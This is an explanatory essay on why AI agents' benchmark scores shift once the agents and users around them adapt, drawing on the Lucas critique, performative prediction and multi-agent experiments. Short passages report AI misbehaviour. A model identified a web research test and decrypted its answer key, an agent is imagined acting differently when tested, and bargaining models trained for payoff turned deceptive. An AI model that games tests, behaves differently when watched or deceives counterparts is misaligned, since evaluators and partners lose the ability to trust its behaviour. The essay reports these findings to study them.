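No single authority sets the regime in a deployment population. In a bargaining market, for example, each partner's owner changes its agent for private reasons, usually without announcing it. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Lucas critique to agent-based models, which simulate many interacting households or traders and have traditionally given them fixed rules. One of its simulations does have a central authority, a government that learns to adjust taxes to maximize households' total welfare. The households learn to take tax rates into account when choosing how much to work and save, so a change in taxes changes their behavior without any retraining.

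Lucas's method for calculating new behavior requires people to understand the change, so his warning applies more easily than his method to populations of agents in deployment.

A single household is also too small to affect tax policy, whereas the partners in the example offer 30 because of this particular agent's threshold. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, treat such feedback as a basic difference between economic and physical systems. People's beliefs affect prices, which then change those beliefs, while planets move the same way whatever anyone believes. Han and colleagues surveyed existing economic simulations and found few in which the agents develop by themselves or the market's rules respond to them.

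Another difference is that language models need not optimize or hold rational expectations. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) had 15 language models forecast prices in a simulated asset market. When all the traders in a market were copies of one model, only three models behaved roughly as rational expectations would predict. Five produced price bubbles, and the other seven avoided bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts.

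*Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) reports a more direct test. In 720 trials, language models played households or chief executives and forecast the growth of their income or profits. Each model had to combine a previous forecast with two new signals. Under the rational benchmark, the weights on these three inputs add up to one, and the weight on one signal doesn't depend on the other signal. Fine-tuning, or additional training on a narrower set of examples, reduced the models' departures from this benchmark but did not eliminate them.

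These findings do not make a benchmark score safer to use. The critique applies to agents, as it does to people who follow rules of thumb, as long as their decision rule depends systematically on the environment. Suppose the owner in the example does no calculations and raises the threshold by half whenever earnings drop by a third or more. This habit may be far from optimal, but it still raises the threshold from 30 to 45. Departures from theory can even make behavior more dependent on the environment. According to *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025), language-model agents form expectations partly from past events that standard equilibrium theory treats as irrelevant.

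Without optimization, an analyst loses a way to work out the new rule in advance. If the owner maximizes profit, knowing the partners' alternatives may be enough to predict the new threshold, but if the owner follows a habit, the analyst has to discover it by observation.

The response may also be abrupt. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that changes in incentives either tipped a population of models into a different stable pattern or had no measurable effect. Near a tipping point, the random seed determined which pattern emerged. An analyst who saw no response to several small changes could therefore be badly wrong about the effect of the next one. These results come from one simulated environment, though, and the explanation of which incentives caused the switches is exploratory.

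The strict version of Lucas's argument does not apply to an agent whose rule is independent of its environment, such as a program with a fixed threshold of 30 that nobody edits. Such an agent can still score lower than it did on the benchmark, but only because it receives new inputs.

### How agents adapt

*Adaptation* is a change in an agent's behavior in response to other agents. It can happen within seconds, because a language model responds to everything in its *context*, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes saved from earlier sessions. If the bargaining agent reads in its notes that other sellers get 45 from the same partners, it may refuse the next offer of 30 without any action by its operator.

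The clearest example is Saxena and colleagues' laboratory market. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast a price at or very near the asset's fundamental value of 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves. When the researchers placed either model among five agents that tended to follow price trends, it first forecast 60 and then began following the trend too. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, did not change. It could respond only to the new prices, its recent forecasts and its earnings.

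Operators can also edit an agent's prompt or the software around it, which takes minutes to do and perhaps days to decide on. Anthropic reported that on April 16, 2026, it added an instruction to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction limited final responses to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25, and weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests later found a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

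This case shows that one edit can change behavior across a whole product overnight, and that a developer's own tests can miss the effect. It isn't an example of strategic adaptation, because Anthropic wanted shorter answers and was not responding to other companies' agents. But a company whose purchasing agent was paying too much could edit the agent's prompt just as quickly.

Retraining changes the weights and has usually been slower, with weeks or months between versions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in March 2026 that it was retraining its Composer model on real interactions with users and producing a new version every five hours. Cursor uses real users partly because simulated ones introduce errors, which is another form of the test-population problem. A company could similarly retrain a bargaining agent on its dealings with other agents.

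Retraining for better results can also change behavior in ways that nobody asked for. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, models trained to get higher payoffs from bargaining became deceptive under several training set-ups. A partner retrained in this way might offer the agent 30 and falsely claim that it can't afford more.

Finally, a population can adapt without any change in the agents themselves, if users replace unsuccessful agents with successful ones. How long this takes depends on the users. Some can switch by changing a setting, while others have to wait for a contract to end. The available example is a simulation, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), in which 512 users choose AI assistants and instructions for them. Users tell each other which model and general attitude they chose and how well they did, but they can't see the strategy that an assistant actually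 follows. Each user compares results with one other user chosen at random, and copies that user's choice with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

where β measures how strongly users respond to payoffs.

The same rule could change the mix of agents that partners use in the bargaining example. Suppose 10 percent of partners use agents that always offer 30 and the rest use agents that always offer 50. Those offering 30 earn 70 per deal, 20 more than the others. If β is 0.1, a user whose agent offers 50 has an 88 percent chance of switching after meeting a user whose agent offers 30, and the chance of the reverse switch is 12 percent. After six rounds of comparison, an average of about 92 percent of partners will offer 30. No partner agent has learned the threshold, and the users may not know that one exists.

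### Do frozen weights make an agent immune?

A developer might object that a model with frozen weights can't change its decision rule. It responds the same way to exactly the same text, apart from some deliberate randomness. If the developer deploys the model after testing without training it further, its decision rule seems to stay the same.

But frozen weights fix only how the model responds to its entire context. The bargaining test measured only how the agent responded to offers with one prompt and no memory of earlier deals. With a different prompt or a year of saved notes, the same model may respond differently to the same offer.

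*ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a separate program chooses an instruction for a frozen language model at each turn of a conversation, such as to cooperate, bargain firmly or withhold information. The program uses a small neural network that learns from earlier turns which instructions are likely to work. Conversation partners also adapt, so an instruction that worked earlier may stop working. On a benchmark of social interaction, the system scored higher than agents with fixed instructions.

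Written rules can change in a similar way. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, gave each agent in a four-bidder auction a set of written strategies, including a rule to bid 90 percent of what the item was worth to it. Under the auction's assumptions, the equilibrium bid is 75 percent of that value. Between rounds, a language model proposed additions, edits and deletions to these strategies, so bids could move towards or away from 75 percent without any change in the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods designed for a stable environment evaluate such edits against outdated versions of the opponents.

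The April problems with Claude Code also came from outside the model's weights. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the models themselves "were not to blame". One of the three faults was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from its context, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive.

Frozen weights are more like the preferences of the household in Lucas's example, which he also held fixed, than like its spending rule. The developer could reply by defining the decision rule as the model's response to every possible context, so that frozen weights do guarantee an unchanged rule and every prompt edit or saved note is just a new input. But this definition would also remove the problem from Lucas's examples. His household has the same preferences and reasons in the same way before and after the government announces a permanent payment, so the announcement could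 count as a new input too. In practice, it matters whether the developer measured the agent's behavior with the prompt and history it will have in deployment, and no test can cover every possible prompt and history.

Developers have an advantage over economists because they can freeze a model's weights and rerun the same model with a new prompt, a different history or different partners. An economist can't return a household to 1965 and give it a different tax system.

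### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently in deployment because it inferred during testing that it was being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web research test, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key. Federico Cassano, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, says that a model can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment. This problem differs from the one Lucas described because it can arise even if partners in deployment behave exactly like those in the test. For example, a bargaining agent might accept 30 when it detects a test but insist on 45 in real use. Developers could prevent this by making the test indistinguishable from deployment,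 but real partners could still learn the agent's threshold later and lower their offers.

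## Does measuring again after each change ever settle down?

Developers can test again when other agents' responses make a score out of date, but the new score may not last either. After partners lowered their offers to the bargaining agent, its developer could have repeated the test and told the owner to raise the threshold. The partners would then have responded to the new threshold, making the second score out of date too. Offers actually settled after one adjustment because the owner then left the threshold alone. If both sides keep adjusting, the measurements may converge, move further apart each time, or cycle.

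### Predictions that change the data

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative* because acting on them changes the outcome. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. In a fixed test population, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

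Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit a new model to it, deploy that model, and repeat. Suppose a model makes a single prediction θ, and outcomes then average 10 + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Each round, the developer sets θ to the latest average.

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 | ε = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
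| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | −2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | −4.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 | 15.9 |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions approach 20. A prediction of 20 produces outcomes that average 20, so retraining would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, which makes it a fixed point of retraining.

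With ε = 1.2, there is also a fixed point, at −50, since 10 − 60 = −50. But each round increases the distance from it by a fifth, so retraining never reaches it. The developer would see the predictions miss by 10, then 12, then 14.4, even though each new model fitted the latest data perfectly. With ε = −1.2, the predictions alternate between the two sides of the fixed point and land further from it each round.

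### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β. The three quantities are as follows.

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move. Changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of data by at most ε, measured by how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
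- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss, meaning the penalty for errors, curves upward. A sharply curved loss keeps the best model from moving far when the data change a little.
- The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.

Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. The example uses squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is between −1 and 1. (The theorem's ε measures the size of the effect, so it is never negative.) Removing 99 percent of the initial distance from the fixed point takes seven rounds if the factor is 0.5 and 90 rounds if it is 0.95. Those 90 rounds would take a developer who retrains once a month seven and a half years, and the population would have to keep responding in the same way throughout.

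The proof needs all three assumptions, and Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which retraining never converges when one of them fails. If the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, for example, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. Even a tiny ε can then make retraining jump between the two ends forever.

A sudden response causes a similar problem. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and all use it otherwise. No forecast is stable in this case. A forecast of 1 empties the road, so the next forecast is 0, which fills the road again.

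Real developers also have only a sample of the data. With samples, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee convergence only if ε is less than half of γ/β, and only to within a chosen distance of the stable model. The amount of data needed in each round rises steeply with the number of variables. Getting ten times closer takes roughly ten times as much data with one variable, and 100,000 times as much with five.

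*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that data the model doesn't affect can help, because they reduce the factor by which distances grow or fall each round. Suppose ε is 1.2, but a quarter of the data come from elsewhere and average 10 whatever the model predicts. Overall outcomes then average 10 + 0.9θ, and retraining converges to 100. However, the stable prediction now depends on outside events too. If the average of the outside data rises from 10 to 20, the stable prediction rises from 100 to 125.

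### A stable model can be a bad one

A developer could also look for the model with the lowest loss on the data that it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this model *performatively optimal*, and it need not be stable.

They use a biased coin to show the difference. Suppose the coin would land heads 70 percent of the time if the forecast were 50 percent, and each point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. Starting from 50 percent, retraining moves the forecast to 70, 74, 74.8 and eventually 75 percent, where it matches the true chance. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent, even though the coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time. The higher forecast lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

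The two kinds of model are close together when feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. When feedback is stronger, the stable model can be much worse. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that it can even be the worst model available, including when retraining converges to it.

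An invented example shows how this can happen. A firm's cost of producing q units is q²/2. The product becomes more useful as more people own it, so each unit sells for 0.8q. At 10 units, the price is 8 and the firm makes a profit of 30. The firm then treats that price as fixed and calculates that its most profitable output is 8 units. Cutting output to 8 lowers the price to 6.4, so the firm cuts output to 6.4, and so on until output and profit are both close to zero. Each cut reduces the firm's profit, although it would have raised profit if the price had stayed the same.

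A developer who only checked whether the numbers had stopped changing would miss this. The firm has to know what the price would be at output levels other than its current one to find the optimum.

### When people re-estimate their own forecasts

Economists had studied a similar process decades earlier, in which households and firms do the retraining. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, considered people who forecast with a regression and update it as data arrive. If people believe the coefficients are b, their decisions make the true coefficients T(b). Rational expectations are a fixed point, where T(b) = b.

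Marcet and Sargent showed that the long-run behavior of these beliefs depends on a simple equation:

rate of change of b = T(b) − b

Under their conditions, people's beliefs can settle only at rational expectations, and whether they do depends on whether this equation moves nearby beliefs towards that point or away from it. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja developed this into a general condition called *expectational stability*, or E-stability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states it in terms of eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how a system stretches or shrinks small disturbances. When the identity matrix is subtracted from T's matrix of slopes, all the eigenvalues of the result must have negative real parts. If b is a single number, the slope of T at the fixed point must be less than 1.

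This condition is weaker than the one for retraining, which also required the slope to be greater than −1, because least squares averages over all past data instead of using only the latest round. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, explain the theory with a market for a perishable good, in which producers choose output before they know the price. If they expect a high price they produce more, which lowers the price, so feedback is negative. If ε = −1.2 and prices are measured as differences from some usual price, producers who expect last year's price forecast 10, −2, 12.4 and so on, with ever larger errors. Producers who expect the average of all past prices forecast 10, 4, 4.4, 4.48 and so on, converging to the fixed point of about 4.55.

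Averaging doesn't help when ε is 1.2. The forecasts go 10, 16, 20.4, 23.9 and keep rising, only more slowly than before.

Language models seem sensitive to the direction of feedback too. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast prices in simulated markets. Prices oscillated and quickly converged to equilibrium under negative feedback, but converged more slowly under positive feedback. Similar experiments with people found a comparable difference. The result appeared only when the models were given at least three past periods and their answers were fairly varied, so it may not hold with other settings.

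Whether beliefs settle down also depends on how people update them. Evans, Honkapohja and Williams (2005), in *Generalized Stochastic Gradient Learning*, studied people who adjust their beliefs in small steps in the direction that reduces their errors. The conditions for convergence differ from E-stability and can depend on the units in which people measure the data. Two populations facing the same economy could therefore reach different outcomes because they learn differently.

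Marcet and Sargent pointed out a weakness in their own assumptions. People in the model act as if the true coefficients were constant and known, although the coefficients keep changing while people learn. People who average over all past data also adapt slowly, so a producer with fifty years of prices will barely react to the first few years of a new regime. People can put more weight on recent data, but if they never stop doing so, random events will keep moving their beliefs. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) notes that learning of this kind can produce booms and busts.

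This research shows a gap between finding the fixed point under a new policy, as Lucas's method of calculating people's new behavior does, and showing that people will reach it. As Evans and McGough put it, having rational expectations is generally not rational unless everyone else has them too. They cite work by Evans and Honkapohja on interest-rate rules that are consistent with the best possible equilibrium but prevent people from learning their way to it. Evans and McGough also found that holding the interest rate constant makes expectations diverge. A constant rate is an extreme case of a central bank responding too weakly to inflation, which lets inflation rise just because people expect it to.

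### Rankings that go round in circles

When several agents are adapting, there may be no single best behavior for any of them to find. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a developer can deploy an agent that always plays rock, always plays paper, or always plays scissors, and scores it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| What the other agents play | Rock agent | Paper agent | Scissors agent |
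|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If most agents play rock in January, the paper agent comes first in a January benchmark. Users switch to it, so by February most agents play paper and the scissors agent comes first. By March most play scissors, and the rock agent comes first. Each ranking is correct for its month, and running more games in January would only have made the developer more confident in a ranking that was about to change. These strategies are *non-transitive*, because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors doesn't beat rock.

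There is a fixed point, where every agent picks each move with probability one third. But every strategy then earns zero on average, so a benchmark run there can't rank them.

One response is to test against past opponents as well as current ones. Zhang and colleagues built auction agents that edited their own written strategies, and kept an archive of earlier versions of all the agents. They tested each proposed edit and the existing strategy against the same archived opponents, with the same random events, and accepted the edit only if the gain was large enough. A comparison group used a common method in which agents revise their strategies after reflecting on their results. In the auction, the comparison group's bids drifted away from equilibrium over 15 rounds, while the bids of agents using the archive stayed close to it. In a second game, in which firms chose how much to produce, a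 measure that equals 1 in equilibrium ended at 0.89 with the archive and 0.52 in the comparison group. The archive may not explain the whole difference, since the method also rejected edits with small gains.

In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy would average zero against an archive with one month of each move. No edit would pass, so an agent that played rock would keep playing it. This would end the cycle for that agent, but an opponent that uses only the latest data would switch to paper and beat it every time.

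Giving more weight to recent results doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms that choose which language model plays each round of a game. Simple versions designed for changing opponents did no better than one that assumed opponents stayed the same.

### When many models retrain together

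Models that would each settle down alone can keep changing when they affect each other. Suppose two companies make predictions, and each company's outcomes average 10 plus 0.5 times its own prediction. As each company retrains on its new outcomes, its predictions approach 20. Now suppose each company's outcomes also rise by 0.6 times the other's prediction. If both start at 0, their predictions go to 10, 21, 33.1 and keep growing, because the combined feedback of 1.1 is greater than 1.

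*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) generalizes this to any number of agents, using a matrix of their effects on one another. Each entry is how far one agent's best response can move when another agent changes by one unit. The matrix's *spectral radius* is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each time it passes through the network. If this factor is less than 1 and each agent's loss is strongly convex, retraining converges to a unique stable state.

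The pattern of influence can matter more than the strength of any one link. If 100 agents form a ring and each affects only its neighbor, with a strength of 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5 and retraining converges. An earlier condition by Narang and colleagues, which combines all the effects into a single number, would give 5 and offer no guarantee. If each agent instead affects all 100 agents, including itself, with a strength of 0.02, the spectral radius is 2. A developer who measured one rival's effect on another would find it very small, yet the population could be unstable.

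Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed noisy systems above 1 in which any method of learning from an agent's own past data suffers steady losses for a time. They don't claim that every system above 1 fails. The matrix records only the size of each effect, so it can indicate danger where positive and negative effects would cancel out.

Developers can make convergence more likely by penalizing each model for moving away from a fixed reference value, but the penalty also pulls predictions away from the average outcome. If the two companies add a penalty for moving away from 0 that is half as strong as their ordinary loss, their predictions settle at 25, while the outcomes average 37.5.

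Other results concern agents that don't settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys work by Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu on when several learners converge and when their behavior becomes chaotic. Mahrous and Di Pietro report that the chaos appears as the learners update more aggressively. They also describe a 2026 result by Gabriele Farina and Juan Perdomo that makes no assumption about how smoothly the data respond. If a learner does about as well in the long run as the best fixed choice would have done, the mixture of all the models it deployed is approximately stable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no single move is stable, but an equal mixture of the three is. An agent's average score over a long period may therefore be predictable even when its score next month isn't.

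### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The convergence theorems mostly assume a strongly convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) examines agents that act on a model's predictions and then train the model on the results. It finds that an equilibrium in which each agent has a single globally best model may not exist. Under standard assumptions, there is always a local equilibrium, in which no small change to a model improves it, and an equilibrium in which agents choose at random among models. Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it, as the example with ε = 1.2 shows.

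Theoretical results are more encouraging for idealized agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies Bayesian agents that include themselves in their model of the world. Under its assumptions, these agents come to predict both themselves and each other accurately. Real language models are far from this ideal, and accurate prediction wouldn't necessarily make behavior constant, because agents could correctly predict a cycle in their behavior and still follow it.

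Populations also may not respond smoothly. The sensitivity ε assumes that a small change in a model has a limited effect on the data, but a population can tip suddenly from one pattern to another, like the drivers who all avoid the road at once. The effects are also hard to measure. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that each entry in their matrix concerns what one agent would do if another deployed something different, and that an outside event can change both agents' behavior and be mistaken for one influencing the other.

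Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model on two dates produces the same data, which matters when agents have memory. The bargaining partners violate this assumption because they lowered their offers to the same agent once they had learned its threshold. The developer can make the assumption hold by waiting for the partners to finish learning before each new test. Someone who tested immediately after the owner raised the threshold would have recorded a score of 0, and might have reversed a change that would soon have improved the score.

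## What happens to AI agents' measured behavior when the agents around them adapt?

An agent's score can change after release because it meets different partners, because its partners adapt to it, or because the agent itself adapts. The score alone doesn't show which happened. In the bargaining example, earnings would fall from 50 to 30 if the old partners learned the agent's threshold, or if the agent moved to a market where everyone had always offered 30. An experiment can isolate adaptation only by changing one of these factors and holding the others fixed.

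### Partners that wait

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive partners in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks stand on opposite sides of a divided kitchen and can't talk. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each side, so they have to settle on the same recipe before time runs out. Each pair plays five games in a row.

Each fixed partner was a simple script that made one recipe whatever the other cook did. The adaptive partners were small neural networks that had trained with those scripts. Because a script never changes its recipe, the networks had learned to wait until they could tell which recipe their partner was making, and then help. Their weights stayed the same during the test, but their actions depended on what the other cook had done so far.

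The tested agent was GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model from OpenAI that had not been trained for the game. It chose actions such as picking up or chopping an ingredient, while ordinary software handled movement. Before each game, it received a summary of its earlier games with the same partner. It succeeded in 100 percent of games with the fixed partners, in both kitchens that Biswas and colleagues used.

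The model's results with adaptive partners depended on the kitchen. It succeeded in 89 percent of games in a kitchen where every partner could make all three recipes, but in 33 percent in a kitchen with six recipes, where each partner could make only two. Its perfect scores with fixed partners didn't show this difference. The second kitchen is larger and has more ingredients, but that alone can't explain the low score, since the model never failed there with a fixed partner.

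A better explanation is that a fixed partner shows which recipe it is making as soon as it picks something up, while an adaptive partner waits for the model to start. If the adaptive partner can make every recipe, it will join in whichever one the model starts, but if it can make only two of the six, a random choice will suit it a third of the time. The model then has to try an ingredient, watch how the partner reacts, and switch if necessary. The model was also adapting, though slowly, by learning from the summaries, and its success rate rose from 16 percent in the first game with a partner to 46 percent in the fifth.

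The fall from 100 to 89 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). An 11-point gap would normally be significant in a large sample, so the model probably played few games with the fixed partners. The fall to 33 percent was far too large to be due to chance.

Biswas and colleagues also trained agents specifically for the game. Some trained with the fixed scripts and others with adaptive partners, whose weights stayed frozen during this training. The table gives their success rates with adaptive partners they had not played with before. PACE and LIAMx are earlier methods for learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

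| Agent | Partners in training | Success if partners can make every recipe | Success if partners can make only some |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 89% | 33% |
| NestRL | Fixed | 63% | – |
| NestRL | Adaptive | 82% | 77% |
| PACE | Fixed | 56% | 38% |
| PACE | Adaptive | 83% | – |
| LIAMx | Fixed | 35% | 28% |
| LIAMx | Adaptive | 92% | – |

The two PACE rows for partners that can make every recipe are the clearest comparison, because they use the same network and learning method and differ only in the training partners. After training with fixed partners, the earlier methods scored about 95 percent with fixed partners but much less with adaptive ones. One reason is that they committed to a recipe first in only 23 to 46 percent of games, so both cooks often stood waiting for each other. The NestRL agent, which had trained with partners that wait, committed first in about 80 percent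 of games.

In the kitchen where partners could make only some recipes, the NestRL agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it to test whether its partner could use it. Partners that could use it fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those that couldn't. The language model started with far more general knowledge but finished 44 points behind the NestRL agent in this kitchen.

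These comparisons don't completely isolate adaptation, because a neural network differs from a script in other ways too. In another of the experiments, agents that had learned the game together succeeded every time with their training partner but in only about 19 percent of games with partners they had not trained with. Some pairs failed even when both agents had learned the same recipe, apparently because each had developed private signals with its old partner. A large drop in score is therefore weak evidence of adaptation unless the experiment also controls for who the partners are.

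### Different opponents without adaptation

Mammadli and colleagues varied only the opponent. They had ten language models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, play each other in five classic games. Each match was a single round, repeated 300 times with no memory of previous matches, so neither side could adapt.

In one of the games, Chicken, each player either dares or swerves, and the worst result comes when both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 percent of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions of Granite never did. The 8B version scored 70 out of 100 and the 3B version 87.5. An agent that nearly always dares does well against opponents that swerve and badly against those that dare. The 8B version might therefore have ranked much higher with the same behavior if the test had included fewer daring models.

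Mammadli and colleagues also calculated how well a developer could do by picking the best model for each known opponent, using a score that combines winnings with running costs. In Cournot competition, where two firms each decide how much to produce, the developer would score 81, compared with 73 for the best single model. In the other four games, knowing the opponent would add at most about 2 points.

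They then let opponents adapt by switching between models from round to round. In Cournot competition, a simple algorithm for choosing models scored 48 against fixed opponents and 72 against adaptive ones. The researchers warn against comparing the two scores because the adaptive opponents were also a different set of players, so the higher score may not be due to adaptation.

Chance can also change an agent's rank, which can be mistaken for adaptation. In Cournot competition, 20 runs were enough to rank two models the same way as the full 300 runs in 95 percent of comparisons. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, that level of agreement took 200 runs. A developer who tests an agent 20 times before release and 20 times afterwards could see its rank change even if none of the agents had changed.

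Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, filled a simulated market with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and replaced a growing share of them with copies of one language model. Each trader responded to the current price, but none retrained or received new instructions, so the market's composition changed without any adaptation. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90.

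The price followed the true value more closely as the share of language models rose. When they made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that placed larger orders for a given gap brought the price back to the true value faster.

In a second experiment, every language model read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. Adding language models now made the market worse. With no noise traders left, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. A single misled trader barely moves the price, but a market full of them moves it far because they all make the same mistake at once.

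Ross and colleagues describe this with a formula. Take the part of each order that the gap between price and value doesn't explain. Suppose this part has variance σ² for each trader and an average correlation of ρ between traders. With N traders, the variance of its average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as traders join, but the second stays the same. In a separate test of seven models in 64 trading scenarios, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. The average error of a hundred such traders would have a variance of about 0.0101, roughly fifty times what it would be if their errors were independent. More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. This last finding is tentative because the 21 pairs came from only seven models.

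A developer might test a trading agent among noise traders and later see its market become unstable. This could happen because many other people have started using the same model, even if no rivals have learned to exploit it.

### How an agent's own history changes its behavior

*When Machines Meet Each Other* has an experiment in which the tested agents' information varied. Fifty GPT-5 agents decided whether to join an activity that becomes more attractive as more agents join. An agent should join if

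its own value of joining + β × number of others joining ≥ price

where β measures how much the agents benefit from each other's company. Each agent forecast how many would join at a series of prices. *When Machines Meet Each Other* compares these forecasts with the equilibrium, in which everyone expects the same number and that number actually joins. The researchers varied how prices moved and how many past rounds the agents saw, but not the model or its basic instructions. The table shows the typical error, in number of participants out of 50.

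| Price path | β = 0.25, shortest history | β = 0.25, longest history | β = 0.75, shortest history | β = 0.75, longest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling steadily | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Swinging less and less | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Swinging more and more | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

With no history, the errors were 6.7 for the lower β and 14.0 for the higher. Seeing only the last round therefore made the forecasts worse on every price path except the steadily rising one. A longer history always helped, though much less when the price swings were shrinking and β was high. If a developer tests an agent without memory and then deploys it with a little memory, it could forecast worse than it did in the test, even if the other agents haven't changed.

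The errors measure distance from the theoretical equilibrium rather than from what the other agents did, so an agent that correctly expected its peers to make mistakes would count as wrong. The paper also gives the longest history as six rounds in one place and thirteen in another. The experiment clearly shows that history changes the model's answers, but it is less clear whether an agent that moved away from equilibrium was responding badly to the agents around it.

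An agent can misjudge the effects of changing its strategy when its opponents are changing theirs too. Suppose four bidders compete in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. The item is worth $80 to the agent. It is worth a random amount between $0 and $100 to each of the three rivals, who bid 90 percent of that amount. If the agent bids $60, it wins about 30 percent of the time and makes an average profit of $5.93. The agent then raises its bid to $72, just as the rivals cut theirs to 70 percent. It now wins every time and makes $8, so the higher bid looks like an improvement. But against the rivals' lower bids, staying at $60 would have made an average of $12.59.

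To avoid this mistake, Zhang and colleagues had agents test each edit against their archive of past opponents, while agents in the comparison group judged edits by their latest results. The team ran the auction 20 times with four agents, each using a frozen Qwen3.5 model. The tested agents and their opponents adapted in both groups, so the groups differed only in how edits were judged.

The comparison group accepted 3.98 edits per round, nearly one per agent, while the agents that tested their edits accepted 0.78 per round in total. By the end, the comparison group's bids were more than twice as far from equilibrium (0.133 against 0.057). Zhang and colleagues also searched for a better strategy to use against each final population. On a scale where items are worth between 0 and 1, they found a gain of 0.049 against the comparison group and 0.010 against the group that tested its edits. This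 suggests that the frequent edits left the comparison group easier to exploit.

Rejecting most edits may have helped by itself, because it keeps an agent near its starting point, and the experiment had no group that never edited to check this against. In the second game, where firms choose how much to produce, both groups moved closer to equilibrium. The distance fell from 0.109 to 0.065 with testing, and from about 0.105 to 0.077 without. Revising strategies in response to changing opponents doesn't always move agents away from equilibrium, though it did in the auction.

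### Evidence from pricing software

For years, businesses have used software to set prices, and its effects in real markets also depend on the competition. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied German gas stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. A station might adopt the software because its local market is already changing, so they used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to estimate the software's effect separately from those changes.

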